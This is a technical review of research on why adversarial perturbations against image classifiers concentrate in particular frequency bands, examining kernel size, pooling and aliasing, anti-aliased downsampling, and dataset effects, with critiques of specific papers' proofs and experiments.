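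For a linear classifier with two classes, the input gradient is a multiple of β, so a small ℓ2 attack has exactly the spectrum of β. If β̂ is sparse, the perturbation is narrow-band. This isn't necessarily a weakness. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that the bias towards sparsity makes two-layer linear convolutional networks maximally robust to attacks whose budget caps the size of each Fourier coefficient separately. The damage from such an attack is proportional to Σ|β̂[d]|, which training minimises.

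The penalty treats all frequencies alike. Shuffling the coefficients of β̂ would not change the penalty, so the data alone determine which frequencies remain. Gunasekar and colleagues also left open what happens with filters smaller than the image, which people use in practice.

### The uncertainty principle and its limits

Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, tried to fill this gap. They argued that small filters turn the preference for sparse spectra into a preference for high frequencies, and that adversarial perturbations inherit it. Their reason is the Fourier uncertainty principle, according to which a signal can't occupy both a small region of space and a small range of frequencies. They take the principle from Ghobber and Jaming (2009), in *On uncertainty principles in the finite dimensional setting*.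 For a filter w that is nonzero at only |S| of D positions, and any set Σ of frequencies with |S||Σ| < D, the inequality becomes

$$\|\hat w\|_{\Sigma^c}\ \ge\ \|w\|_2\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{|S||\Sigma|/D}}\right)^{-1}$$

The left side is the length of the part of the spectrum that lies outside Σ. For a three-pixel filter on a row of 32 pixels, at least 10% of the energy must lie outside the three lowest Fourier coefficients. Since Σ can be any set of frequencies, at least 10% must also lie outside the three highest. The principle therefore implies that a small filter has a broad spectrum, but not that the spectrum favours high or low frequencies.

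A network with three-pixel filters can learn filters that favor either low or high frequencies. For example, the blur filter (1, 2, 1) has about 92% of its energy in the lower half of the frequency range, while the edge filter (−1, 2, −1) has about 92% in the upper half.

Caro and colleagues state as a theorem that concentrating each filter in space increases the concentration of energy at high frequencies in β̂. The main text sketches a proof that ends with the inequality ‖β̂‖₂ ≤ ∏‖ŵ_l‖₂. This limits the total energy of β̂ and doesn't restrict where that energy lies. The full proof, in an appendix, has a similar problem. It uses the inequality

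$$\kappa(\Omega,\beta)\le\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\kappa(\Omega,w_l)$$

where Ω is the set of low frequencies and κ(Ω, w) is the length of the part of ŵ inside Ω divided by the whole length of ŵ. The corresponding inequality is true for lengths, but it fails for shares because the product of the filters also has a smaller total length. Three (1, 2, 1) filters in a row are a counterexample. The inequality would allow them at most 79% of their energy in the lower half of the range, whereas they actually have 99.7% there. Stacking small filters can make a network more low-pass.

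The proof has another gap in its treatment of single filters. The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the combined energy outside the spatial region and outside Ω. Caro and colleagues infer that when the energy outside the spatial region falls, the energy outside Ω must rise, but it need not if the combined energy is above the minimum. They also leave the final dense layer out of β, although that layer has no size limit and can strengthen or weaken almost any frequency before the gradient reaches the image.

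Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, derived exact penalties for two-layer linear networks with a few kernel sizes. (The kernel size is the width of the filter.) For kernel size 2 and one filter, the penalty is

$$2\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\ \sum_{d=0}^{D-1}\frac{|\hat\beta[d]|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi d/D)}}$$

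A positive α penalises low frequencies less than high ones, and a negative α does the reverse. Because the minimisation chooses α separately for each predictor, the penalty doesn't inherently favour either end of the spectrum. Jagadeesan and colleagues say that with a single training example, the network learns a low-pass or a high-pass filter depending on that example, a result they credit to Yun and colleagues. For greyscale images, using more filters in the layer doesn't change the penalty.

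One can work out the best predictor for a single training image x from these penalties.

| Kernel size | What the penalty measures | Best predictor for one image x |
|---|---|---|
| As wide as the image | Sum of the sizes of the Fourier coefficients | A single wave at the strongest frequency in x |
| 2 | Energy, with low or high frequencies made cheaper | x blurred with weights 1, 2, 1 if neighbouring pixels tend to agree, or filtered with −1, 2, −1 if they tend to differ |
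| 1 | Energy, equal at all frequencies | x itself |

This suggests a better argument for the claim Caro and colleagues wanted to prove. The strongest frequencies in a photograph are very low, so a full-width network puts all its energy there. A smaller kernel spreads the energy over the rest of the image's spectrum, and so towards higher frequencies. If an image's strongest frequency were high, a smaller kernel would spread the energy downwards instead. The effect of kernel size would then depend on the images as much as on the network. The argument covers only one example and two linear layers, so at best it explains a tendency.

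### What Caro's experiments found

Caro and colleagues' experiments are more convincing than their theorem. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one or three hidden layers, with and without activation functions, and attacked every test image with 1,000 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A network with activation functions has no single β, so they used the gradient of its output with respect to the image instead.

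With full-width filters, the perturbation spectra were sparse, as the theory for linear networks predicts. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of a spectrum's coefficients, is small when few frequencies hold most of the energy. For linear networks with three hidden layers, this norm was 265 with full-width filters, 504 with fully connected layers and 550 with small filters. The ℓ2 norms were much closer, at 17, 21 and 21. Small filters therefore gave the broadest spectra, which fits the uncertainty principle. Their perturbations had more high-frequency energy than those of the full-width networks, but the energy was not confined to a narrow band.

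To test the effect of kernel size directly, Caro and colleagues trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 with kernels from 3 × 3 to 32 × 32, the full size of the image. As the kernel grew, a smaller share of the energy in β lay above about 7.5 cycles per image, out of a maximum of 16. The differences were larger with three hidden layers than with one. Because the test changes only the kernel size and keeps the data fixed, it is good evidence that kernel size affects the spectrum of the weights.

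Weight sharing must contribute to the effect along with small filters. Caro and colleagues also trained locally connected networks, which have filters of the same size but learn separate weights at each position. Perturbations for these networks had less high-frequency energy than those for the small-filter convolutional networks, particularly with three hidden layers. The uncertainty principle applies to each local filter whether or not the network reuses it elsewhere, so it can't explain this difference by itself. The locally connected networks were also less accurate (54% against 63% among versions with activation functions), which may account for part of the difference in high-frequency energy.

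The journal version of this work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), extended the comparison to five datasets. Caro and colleagues measured the half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies. Small filters gave higher values than full-width filters on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The results were different on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which Caro and colleagues attribute to the lack of useful fine detail in those images.

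They also added artificial signals to CIFAR-10 to find out which frequencies each design can learn from. For each class they drew a random pattern, kept only a low, middle or high band of its frequencies, and added the result to every training and test image of that class. A network that learned to detect the patterns could classify every image correctly. The table gives the test accuracy of the linear networks in percent.

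| Network | Hidden layers | No signal | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width filters | 1 | 39.8 | 100.0 | 41.03 | 41.38 |
| Full-width filters | 3 | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.80 | 40.97 |
| Small filters | 1 | 41.8 | 100.0 | 49.99 | 53.60 |
| Small filters | 3 | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.17 | 98.47 |
| Small filters, no weight sharing | 1 | 40.7 | 100.0 | 44.39 | 46.23 |
| Small filters, no weight sharing | 3 | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.36 | 54.73 |

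The gap between 98.47% and 40.97% in the high band is large, but the three-layer network with small filters also learned the middle band almost perfectly, and every network learned the low band. A network that can pick up a weak signal almost anywhere in the spectrum would explain this result at least as well as one that prefers high frequencies. Caro and colleagues made the signal 1,000 times weaker in the high band than in the low one, to allow for the greater energy of natural images at low frequencies, so the rows of the table are easier to compare than the columns. The experiment also involved no attacks, so it tested what the networks learn and is only indirect evidence about their perturbations.

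When the planted signal occupied a random 20% of frequencies, the linear full-width network scored 70% and the fully connected one 53%. With 10% of frequencies, the full-width network rose to 80% and the fully connected one fell to 45%. This agrees with the preference for sparse spectra that Gunasekar and colleagues derived. The small-filter network still did best, scoring 97% with 20% of frequencies and 92% with 10%.

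Caro and colleagues then compared a ResNet-18 with ViTs, which have almost no convolutions. They trained ViTs with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels to about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and stopped training the ResNet at a similar accuracy. The perturbations against all three ViTs had more low-frequency energy than those against the ResNet, and smaller patches led to higher-frequency perturbations. In a later paper, they found the same contrast in pretrained ImageNet models.

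A ViT uses the same weights to turn each patch into a vector, which amounts to a convolution whose stride equals the patch size. Caro and colleagues built a variant with separate weights for each patch, and its perturbations moved to still lower frequencies at every patch size. With 4-pixel patches, the two versions had the same accuracy of about 80%. With the other two patch sizes, the variant was about 4 points less accurate, so the 4-pixel comparison is the cleanest.

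The frequencies that attacks use also change during training. Early on, PGD perturbations against a ResNet-18 had most of their energy at low frequencies and needed to be larger to succeed. They moved towards higher frequencies as the network learned. The network's design stayed the same throughout, so design alone can't determine which frequencies attacks use, and a comparison of two designs can depend on how long each has trained.

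### From weights to perturbations to robustness

Caro and colleagues found only a weak to moderate match between the spectrum of a network's weights and the spectrum of attacks on it. The rank correlation was 0.24 to 0.35 for linear networks and 0.28 to 0.50 for networks with activation functions. If the architecture sets the attack's spectrum through the weights, the match should be close, and for a linear network with two classes and a small ℓ2 attack the correlation should be 1. Caro and colleagues suggest that an attack needs just enough change to cross into another class and may use only some of the directions available to it. The sign step of ℓ∞ PGD and the mixing of gradients from ten classes probably weaken the match too. With correlations this low, a change in the weights' spectrum is only a rough guide to the change in the attack's.

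The attack succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of the test images for every design, including the ViTs and the fully connected networks. The 2020 paper says in its abstract that larger kernels or no convolutions reduce the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". The 2024 abstract omits this qualification. With success rates this close to 100%, the experiment can't reveal moderate differences in robustness. Measuring those would need smaller perturbation budgets. The experiment does show that moving the perturbations to lower frequencies didn't protect any of these networks at 8/255.

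Later work on larger kernels looks more favourable to this view at first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, studied RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels of up to 31 × 31 pixels. They replaced all its large kernels with 3 × 3 ones and retrained the network with the same data augmentation and schedule.

| Test | 31 × 31 kernels | 3 × 3 kernels |
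|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A (natural photographs that fool classifiers) | 29.4% | 14.6% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C (noise, blur and other corruptions) | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 43.9% | 32.9% |
| Accuracy lost with 50% of the foreground information hidden | 25.1 points | 61.8 points |
| Accuracy lost to random noise at 70% of the highest frequency | 5.0 points | 10.6 points |

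The last row is closest to the claim of Caro and colleagues, because the network with small kernels lost twice as much accuracy to high-frequency noise. However, random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, and none of the five tests uses PGD. The effect of kernel size also levels off. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt with different kernel sizes, its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 5.2% at 3 × 3 to 9.9% at 13 × 13, but only to 10.7% at 51 × 51. Its ordinary ImageNet accuracy also rose, from 79.4% to 81.6%, so larger kernels made it a better classifier in general.

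They did run PGD on the original RepLKNet, and it kept more accuracy than a ResNet-50 and a ViT. But they used only five steps when they varied the budget, while Caro and colleagues used 1,000, and the three networks differ in much more than kernel size. Attacking the 3 × 3 version with the same PGD settings would have isolated the effect of kernel size, but they don't report doing so.

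## The view that pooling and downsampling add high frequencies to the attack

Downsampling in a convolutional network can add high frequencies to the input gradient, whatever the kernel size. A ResNet-50 halves the spatial resolution of a 224-pixel image five times by its last layers. Each halving merges or drops values in the forward pass, so the backward pass that computes the gradient has to spread one value over several positions.

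### How a stride of two makes a checkerboard

A convolution with stride 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect with a 16 × 16 image in which every pixel is 1, and the filter

$$k=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter covers the image in 64 separate blocks, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore the filter repeated 64 times, with 1 at three pixels of each block and −1 at the fourth, even though the image is uniform. With stride 1, every pixel away from the edges would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, and its derivative would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

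Because this gradient repeats every two pixels, its Fourier transform has only four nonzero coefficients. One is for the uniform part, and the other three are for patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel horizontally, vertically or in both directions. With this filter all four coefficients have the same size, so 75% of the energy lies at 8 cycles per image, the highest frequency a 16-pixel grid can represent.

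In a real network, the gradient arriving from later layers varies from place to place. The backward pass puts zeros between its values, which copies its spectrum to higher frequencies, and then applies the filter in reverse. On a 32-pixel grid, for example, a pattern of 2 cycles also appears at 14 cycles, with a strength that depends on the filter. Patterns that begin in later layers have longer periods because cells there cover more pixels. In a ResNet-50, the five halvings of resolution start patterns that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels.

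Max-pooling over 2 × 2 blocks keeps the largest value in each block, so that position gets the whole gradient and the other three get zero. Average-pooling gives each position a quarter. If the gradient from later layers is 1 everywhere, variation within blocks makes up 75% of the max-pooling gradient's energy. The average-pooling gradient is 1/4 everywhere, which is the uniform part of the max-pooling gradient and has half the norm of the full max-pooling gradient.

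### Gradient spectra in trained networks

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured this in a ResNet-50 while studying why gradient-based explanation methods produce noisy maps of the image regions a classifier uses. They computed the gradient's Fourier amplitudes, averaged them in rings, and fitted a line to each spectrum, where a slope nearer zero means more high-frequency power. The slope jumped at each max-pooling layer as they followed the gradient back towards the image. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the high-frequency power. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so at least part of the effect comes from the network's design rather than from training.

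Max-pooling can't be the only source of the high frequencies. The gradient-based explanations for a ConvNeXt and a ViT also had excess high-frequency power, and neither design uses max-pooling, though both have strided steps.

Muzellec and colleagues treat the high frequencies as artefacts, partly because a gradient without them predicted small changes in the network's output almost as well. But an attacker can use them, because where one value in each pooling block is clearly the largest, the derivative is exact and a small enough step along its fine patterns raises the loss. After a larger step, another value may become the largest, and the old gradient then no longer applies. Muzellec and colleagues ran no attacks, so their spectra don't show how far an attacker could move along these patterns and still raise the loss.

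Removing the checkerboard from the gradient would not make a classifier more robust if the classifier itself stayed the same. Herdt and colleagues tried one such repair, which alters only the backward pass. At each strided convolution, it averages four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction, which cancels the checkerboard exactly. Every prediction stays the same, so the original perturbations would work as well as before, though an attacker who used the repaired gradient might do worse.

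### What average-pooling does for robustness

Average-pooling changes the classifier itself, so it could bring a real gain. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that in a randomly initialised network with n average-pooling layers, which average over a₁, …, aₙ values without overlap, the length of each output's gradient scales as

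$$\|\partial_x f_k\|_2\ \propto\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_1a_2\cdots a_n}}$$

Each 2 × 2 average halves the norm of the gradient, so three of them should reduce it by a factor of eight. Strided convolutions give no such reduction, because their random initial weights are larger than the fixed weights of an average.

The paper tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks for each kind of pooling, each with three such layers. Clean accuracy hardly differed. The average-pooling networks were more robust than those with strides or max-pooling, but less so than the theorem suggests, because training made their gradients about ten times longer than at initialisation. One likely reason is that averaging shrinks the differences between the outputs as well as the gradient, and training has to enlarge both again to separate the classes. The larger of the two PGD budgets in the paper's main experiments was only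 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255. The result supports a real but modest gain against weak attacks, and it concerns the gradient's length, not its spectrum.

### Aliasing

Downsampling also matters in the forward pass. A grid can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so downsampling lowers this limit. If a network keeps every second value of a pattern above the new limit, the pattern reappears as a coarser one, which is called aliasing. For example, a wave of 14 cycles on a 32-pixel row becomes a wave of 2 cycles on the 16 remaining values, and a pattern that alternates between +ε and −ε becomes a uniform +ε.

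Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, describe what this does to the spectrum. For a grid of N × N values that a network halves in each direction, their formula comes to

$$F'(u,v)=\tfrac14\Big[F(u,v)+F\big(u+\tfrac N2,v\big)+F\big(u,v+\tfrac N2\big)+F\big(u+\tfrac N2,v+\tfrac N2\big)\Big]$$

where F is the spectrum before downsampling and F′ is the spectrum afterwards. Four frequencies add up at every point of the new spectrum, and later layers can't separate them within one channel. The checkerboard is the same sum run backwards: the gradient at one coarse frequency passes to all four frequencies that fold onto it.

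Through aliasing, an attacker could hide a strong coarse signal in a fine pattern that people hardly notice. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, built a toy system that measures horizontal changes in an image with a stride of 2. Their attack, with a budget of 16/255, changes the pixels that the stride keeps and uses the skipped ones to disguise the change. The output looks completely different although the image looks the same. For this to work in a real network, the filter before the stride must also let the fine pattern through.

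Ribeiro and Schön looked for signs of this in a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. At each downsampling step, they counted a frequency as aliased if folded components contributed noticeably to it. About half of the frequencies were aliased, and the proportion was nearly the same for images the network classified correctly and incorrectly. A 100-step PGD attack raised the proportion only slightly, and they concluded that aliasing didn't seem to be the main weakness the attack exploited. But their measure ignores how much of the perturbation passes through the aliased frequencies, so an attack could work entirely through frequencies that were already aliased without changing the count.

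### Anti-aliased networks under attack

A more direct test is to remove aliasing from a network and then attack it. Gradient masking can make this test misleading, because the network's gradient misdirects the attack even though successful perturbations still exist. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many earlier defences relied on gradient masking and failed once stronger attacks appeared.

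Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba blurred the feature maps before each downsampling step. To limit the high frequencies that the ReLU activation creates by setting negative values to zero, they also doubled the resolution around it, blurred, and shifted each channel so that at least 60% of its values passed through. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, with 20 steps for PGD.

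| Network | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 26.8 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Blurred input only | 90.8 | 27.2 | 29.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.4 | 39.8 | 61.7 | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.6 | 51.3 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 42.1 |
| Adversarial training, first two blocks anti-aliased | 83.0 | 53.3 | 74.2 | 62.6 | 39.5 |

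Anti-aliasing alone helped a great deal at 2/255 but almost not at all at 8/255. Some of the gain may come from the channel shift, which makes the network more nearly linear, rather than from reduced aliasing. On the ResNet-50, blurring without the shift did much worse. Anti-aliasing also lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 66.6% to 48.5%.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba dismiss gradient masking because their changes are differentiable and work the same way in training and testing, but ordinary differentiable networks can mask their gradients too. They used neither AutoAttack nor any gradient-free attack, and one of their ℓ2 results may reflect masking. With adversarial training and anti-aliasing on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under single-step attacks fell only from 56.3% to 54.4% as the budget grew fourfold. PGD lowered it further, to 47.1%, so the single-step attack missed perturbations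 that PGD found.

Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, removed aliasing from downsampling completely. Their layer, FLC pooling, transforms the feature map to the frequency domain, keeps only the frequencies that the smaller grid can hold, and transforms back. With normal training on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD at 1/255 only from 7.2% to 10.0%, and they say that removing aliasing is not enough on its own.

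The layer made a large difference when combined with FGSM adversarial training. Training on single-step attacks takes little compute, but it often ends in catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists FGSM but has almost no defence against PGD. The table shows accuracy in percent for a PreAct-ResNet-18 (a ResNet-18 with its layers in a slightly different order) on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. BlurPool is an earlier method that blurs before downsampling, which reduces aliasing but doesn't eliminate it.

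| Downsampling in the FGSM-trained network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.8 | 90.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Standard, training stopped early | 82.9 | 61.7 | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| BlurPool | 86.2 | 78.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| FLC pooling | 84.8 | 58.3 | 38.4 | 36.7 |

The standard network is harder to attack only with its own single-step gradient. The network with FLC pooling is actually more robust, since AutoAttack lowers its accuracy less than two points further than PGD does. FLC pooling helps mostly by making fast training work. In a separate comparison, ordinary PGD training with standard downsampling reached 40.4% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for FLC, but took more than three times as long per epoch. The paper labels these figures AutoAttack, but the FLC value matches its PGD result. On CIFAR-100, where the standard network didn't overfit in this way, FLC raised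 AutoAttack accuracy only from 11.1% to 15.4%.

Cutting a spectrum off sharply causes ripples around edges in the downsampled image. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) therefore introduces ASAP, which fades out the higher frequencies with a smooth window before the cut. On ImageNet, without adversarial training, a ResNet-50 with ASAP had 57.7% accuracy under FGSM at 1/255, compared with 36.0% for the standard network. Under APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically, the accuracies were 0.67% and 0.07%. The gain under FGSM was therefore almost entirely protection against a single gradient step. None of the five designs tested in the paper exceeded 1.4% under APGD.

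With FGSM training on CIFAR-10, ASAP again helped mainly by preventing collapse. The figures are percent accuracy under PGD at 8/255, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Network | Standard | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.1 ± 14.9 | 32.2 ± 0.7 | 32.7 ± 0.6 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 23.4 ± 16.4 | 29.7 ± 11.8 | 37.6 ± 0.2 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.5 ± 0.4 | 33.2 ± 0.2 | 33.2 ± 0.1 |

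The large deviations suggest that only some runs collapsed. At least one run with FLC pooling seems to have collapsed on the wide network, so being free of aliasing doesn't guarantee stable training. On the PreAct-ResNet-18, the standard network stayed stable and the alternatives gained less than a point. The same standard network had fallen to 0.2% in the 2022 experiments, so the benefit of anti-aliasing depends heavily on the training settings.

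Later work has extended the idea without settling the question of strong attacks. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that anti-aliased downsampling reduces the effect of Gaussian noise in proportion to the square of the downsampling factor. Random noise spreads over all frequencies, so a filter removes most of it, but an attacker can move the perturbation into the frequencies that the filter keeps. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) shifts high frequencies to lower ones before downsampling instead of deleting them, and credits this with better accuracy and robustness in networks that label every pixel. Keeping high frequencies can be essential for some tasks. *Beware of Aliases* (2024) found that plain FLC pooling, which deletes them, gave unusable results for sharpening blurred photographs.

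Anti-aliasing may also change the perturbation's spectrum. In the 2022 experiments, AutoAttack perturbations against the standard FGSM-trained network consisted largely of fine detail, while those against the FLC network altered the overall structure of the image. But the standard network had collapsed in training and the FLC network hadn't, so the difference could come from successful adversarial training rather than from the pooling. Comparing perturbations against two normally trained networks that differ only in their downsampling would separate the two explanations.

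## The view that the training data decide the band

A ResNet-18 has the same small filters and strides whether it is trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. If the filters and strides determined the band where perturbations concentrate, attacks on the two networks should have similar spectra. Maiya and colleagues found that the spectra differ and concluded that the band depends on the dataset.

They think people came to believe that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise because the perturbations are invisible to humans and because early defences that blurred images or compressed them as JPEGs seemed to work. Most tests of these defences used CIFAR-10, and the results were much less convincing on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet.

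### One network design on three datasets

Maiya and colleagues used ℓ∞ PGD to attack normally trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. They measured how strongly each network's largest output responded to each DCT frequency of the perturbation, averaged over the validation images. The response was strongest towards the high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low to middle frequencies on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet.

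They also ran attacks confined to one frequency at a time. High-frequency attacks did more damage than low-frequency ones only against the CIFAR-10 network. The sign step leaks energy to high frequencies, but this can't explain the result, because the leak should have helped the low-frequency attacks on CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than the others, so part of the contrast could come from image size. Maiya and colleagues checked this by shrinking the Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet pictures and training new networks on them, and they saw similar behaviour. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, give better evidence by comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size. They attacked a ResNet-18 on each dataset and added filtered PGD perturbations to clean images. On CIFAR-10 the high-frequency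 part did more damage than a low-frequency part of the same bandwidth, but on CIFAR-100 the low-frequency part did more. The network and the image size were the same, so the difference must come from the pictures, the labels or the way training responded to them.

In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues deleted random frequencies from the training images to find out which ones a network needs for learning. They used four bands and nine deletion rates for each dataset, and tested the networks on ordinary images. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting very high proportions of the highest band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. The trend fits their argument, but the datasets have 10, 200 and 1,000 classes, and telling 1,000 classes apart with any kind of information missing is harder than telling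 10 apart.

They repeated the gradient measurement with VGG-16 to find out whether the network design mattered, and saw the same trends. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are both convolutional networks that mostly use 3 × 3 filters and downsample several times. Only ResNet-18 has skip connections, so the matching trends show that these connections don't cause the contrast between datasets. The check included no transformer or network with large filters, so it can't rule out an effect of network design.

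### Changing the images and keeping the network

Datasets differ in many ways at once. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) instead edited the frequencies of a single dataset and retrained the same network. They measured the margin, the length of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the predicted class, while restricting the perturbation to one small block of DCT frequencies at a time. A small margin means that the network is vulnerable in that block.

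They hypothesize that a network only builds decision boundaries along directions that help separate the training classes. They first tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 held noise. A fully connected network had a median margin of 2.5 along the useful direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace of the noise.

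On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. They then reversed the order of the DCT coefficients in every image, so that coarse patterns became fine ones and the reverse:

$$x'=D^{-1}\big(\mathrm{flip}(D(x))\big)$$

The margins of networks trained on the flipped images also flipped, though not exactly. The network design was the same, so it can't alone have caused the small margins at low frequencies.

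On CIFAR-10 the margins were nearly equal across the spectrum, so flipping the images had little visible effect until the networks were adversarially trained. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, against ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 1, and recorded the spectrum of the perturbations in every epoch. Throughout training, the energy stayed at low frequencies when the images were ordinary and at high frequencies, with hardly any at low ones, when they were flipped. This is the most direct evidence that the data can move a PGD spectrum from one end of the range to the other, but it comes from adversarially trained networks.

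Reversing the order of an image's DCT coefficients is a less drastic change for a convolutional network than it looks, because it is nearly the same as multiplying the image by a pixel checkerboard of +1 and −1. If the weights of a 3 × 3 filter are multiplied by the same checkerboard, its output on the flipped image is nearly the same as the original filter's output on the original image, up to a sign that alternates between positions. Small filters can therefore adapt to either end of the spectrum, which agrees with the kernel-size penalties that Jagadeesan and colleagues derived.

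Later steps such as ReLU and strides don't treat ordinary and flipped images equally, which affects accuracy under attack. DenseNet-121 had 54.9% accuracy under attack when trained and tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and 42.3% with flipped ones. VGG-19 and ResNet-18 lost about 15 points each. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues transformed the attack's budget along with the images, so the attacker could make the same changes in both cases. They did not tune the training for flipped images, which may explain part of the loss. On MNIST, one network lost 1.3 points and the other gained 1.7.

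Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest quarter of the DCT coefficients. Its margins at high frequencies grew very large, so attacks of ordinary size stopped working there. Its accuracy on unfiltered test images was still 89.7%. A network trained on ordinary images had 93.0% accuracy on the same test images but only 27.5% on filtered ones. The fine detail in CIFAR-10 therefore helps classification a little, and networks that learn to use it become vulnerable at high frequencies.

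### The same training constraint on different datasets

If the data matter this much, a training method that changes frequency reliance should work on some datasets and fail on others. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with a penalty that asks the network to give similar outputs for an image and a filtered copy of it:

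$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\|f(x)-f(x^{\text{low}})\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\|f(x)-f(x^{\text{high}})\|_2^2$$

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, f gives the network's outputs before they become probabilities, and x^low and x^high are the low-pass and high-pass copies of x. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and Small ImageNet, which they built by grouping ImageNet images into ten broad classes. The table shows the best accuracy among the filter settings they tried, under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (about 8/255).

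| Penalty | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass copy only | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Low-pass and high-pass copies | 30% | 12% | 36% |

The low-pass penalty gave substantial robustness on SVHN and none on the other two datasets, a difference of 0.41 in adversarial accuracy. Bernhard and colleagues attribute this to the spectra of the data. House numbers are legible from their coarse shapes, and a normally trained SVHN network was sensitive to low-frequency noise but not to high-frequency noise, while the CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both. When they also filtered the CIFAR-10 images used for training and attack, the low-pass penalty gave up to 11% accuracy, which supports their explanation.

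The comparison has a serious confound because each dataset had its own network. SVHN had a VGG-based design, CIFAR-10 had a wide ResNet, and Small ImageNet had MobileNetV2 (a small network meant for phones). Digits are also easier to classify than animals and vehicles. Even on SVHN, a weaker filter that kept more frequencies gave 0%. The experiment shows that a frequency constraint doesn't transfer reliably between settings, but not that the data account for the whole 0.41.

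### How adversarial training moves the spectrum

Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training shifted networks' sensitivity from high to low frequencies only on CIFAR-10, although many researchers had described this as its general effect. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more effective before adversarial training and low-frequency attacks were more effective afterwards. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, the networks' responses were already at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further. Accuracy under single-frequency attacks improved across the whole spectrum on these two datasets, and the ranking of the frequencies stayed about the same.

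Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that during adversarial training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the perturbations had hardly any high-frequency energy, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. These measurements don't fit the explanation that PGD attacks the high frequencies and the network learns to ignore them. They attribute the result to the fact that moving training points slightly in one direction can make a network stop using another direction.

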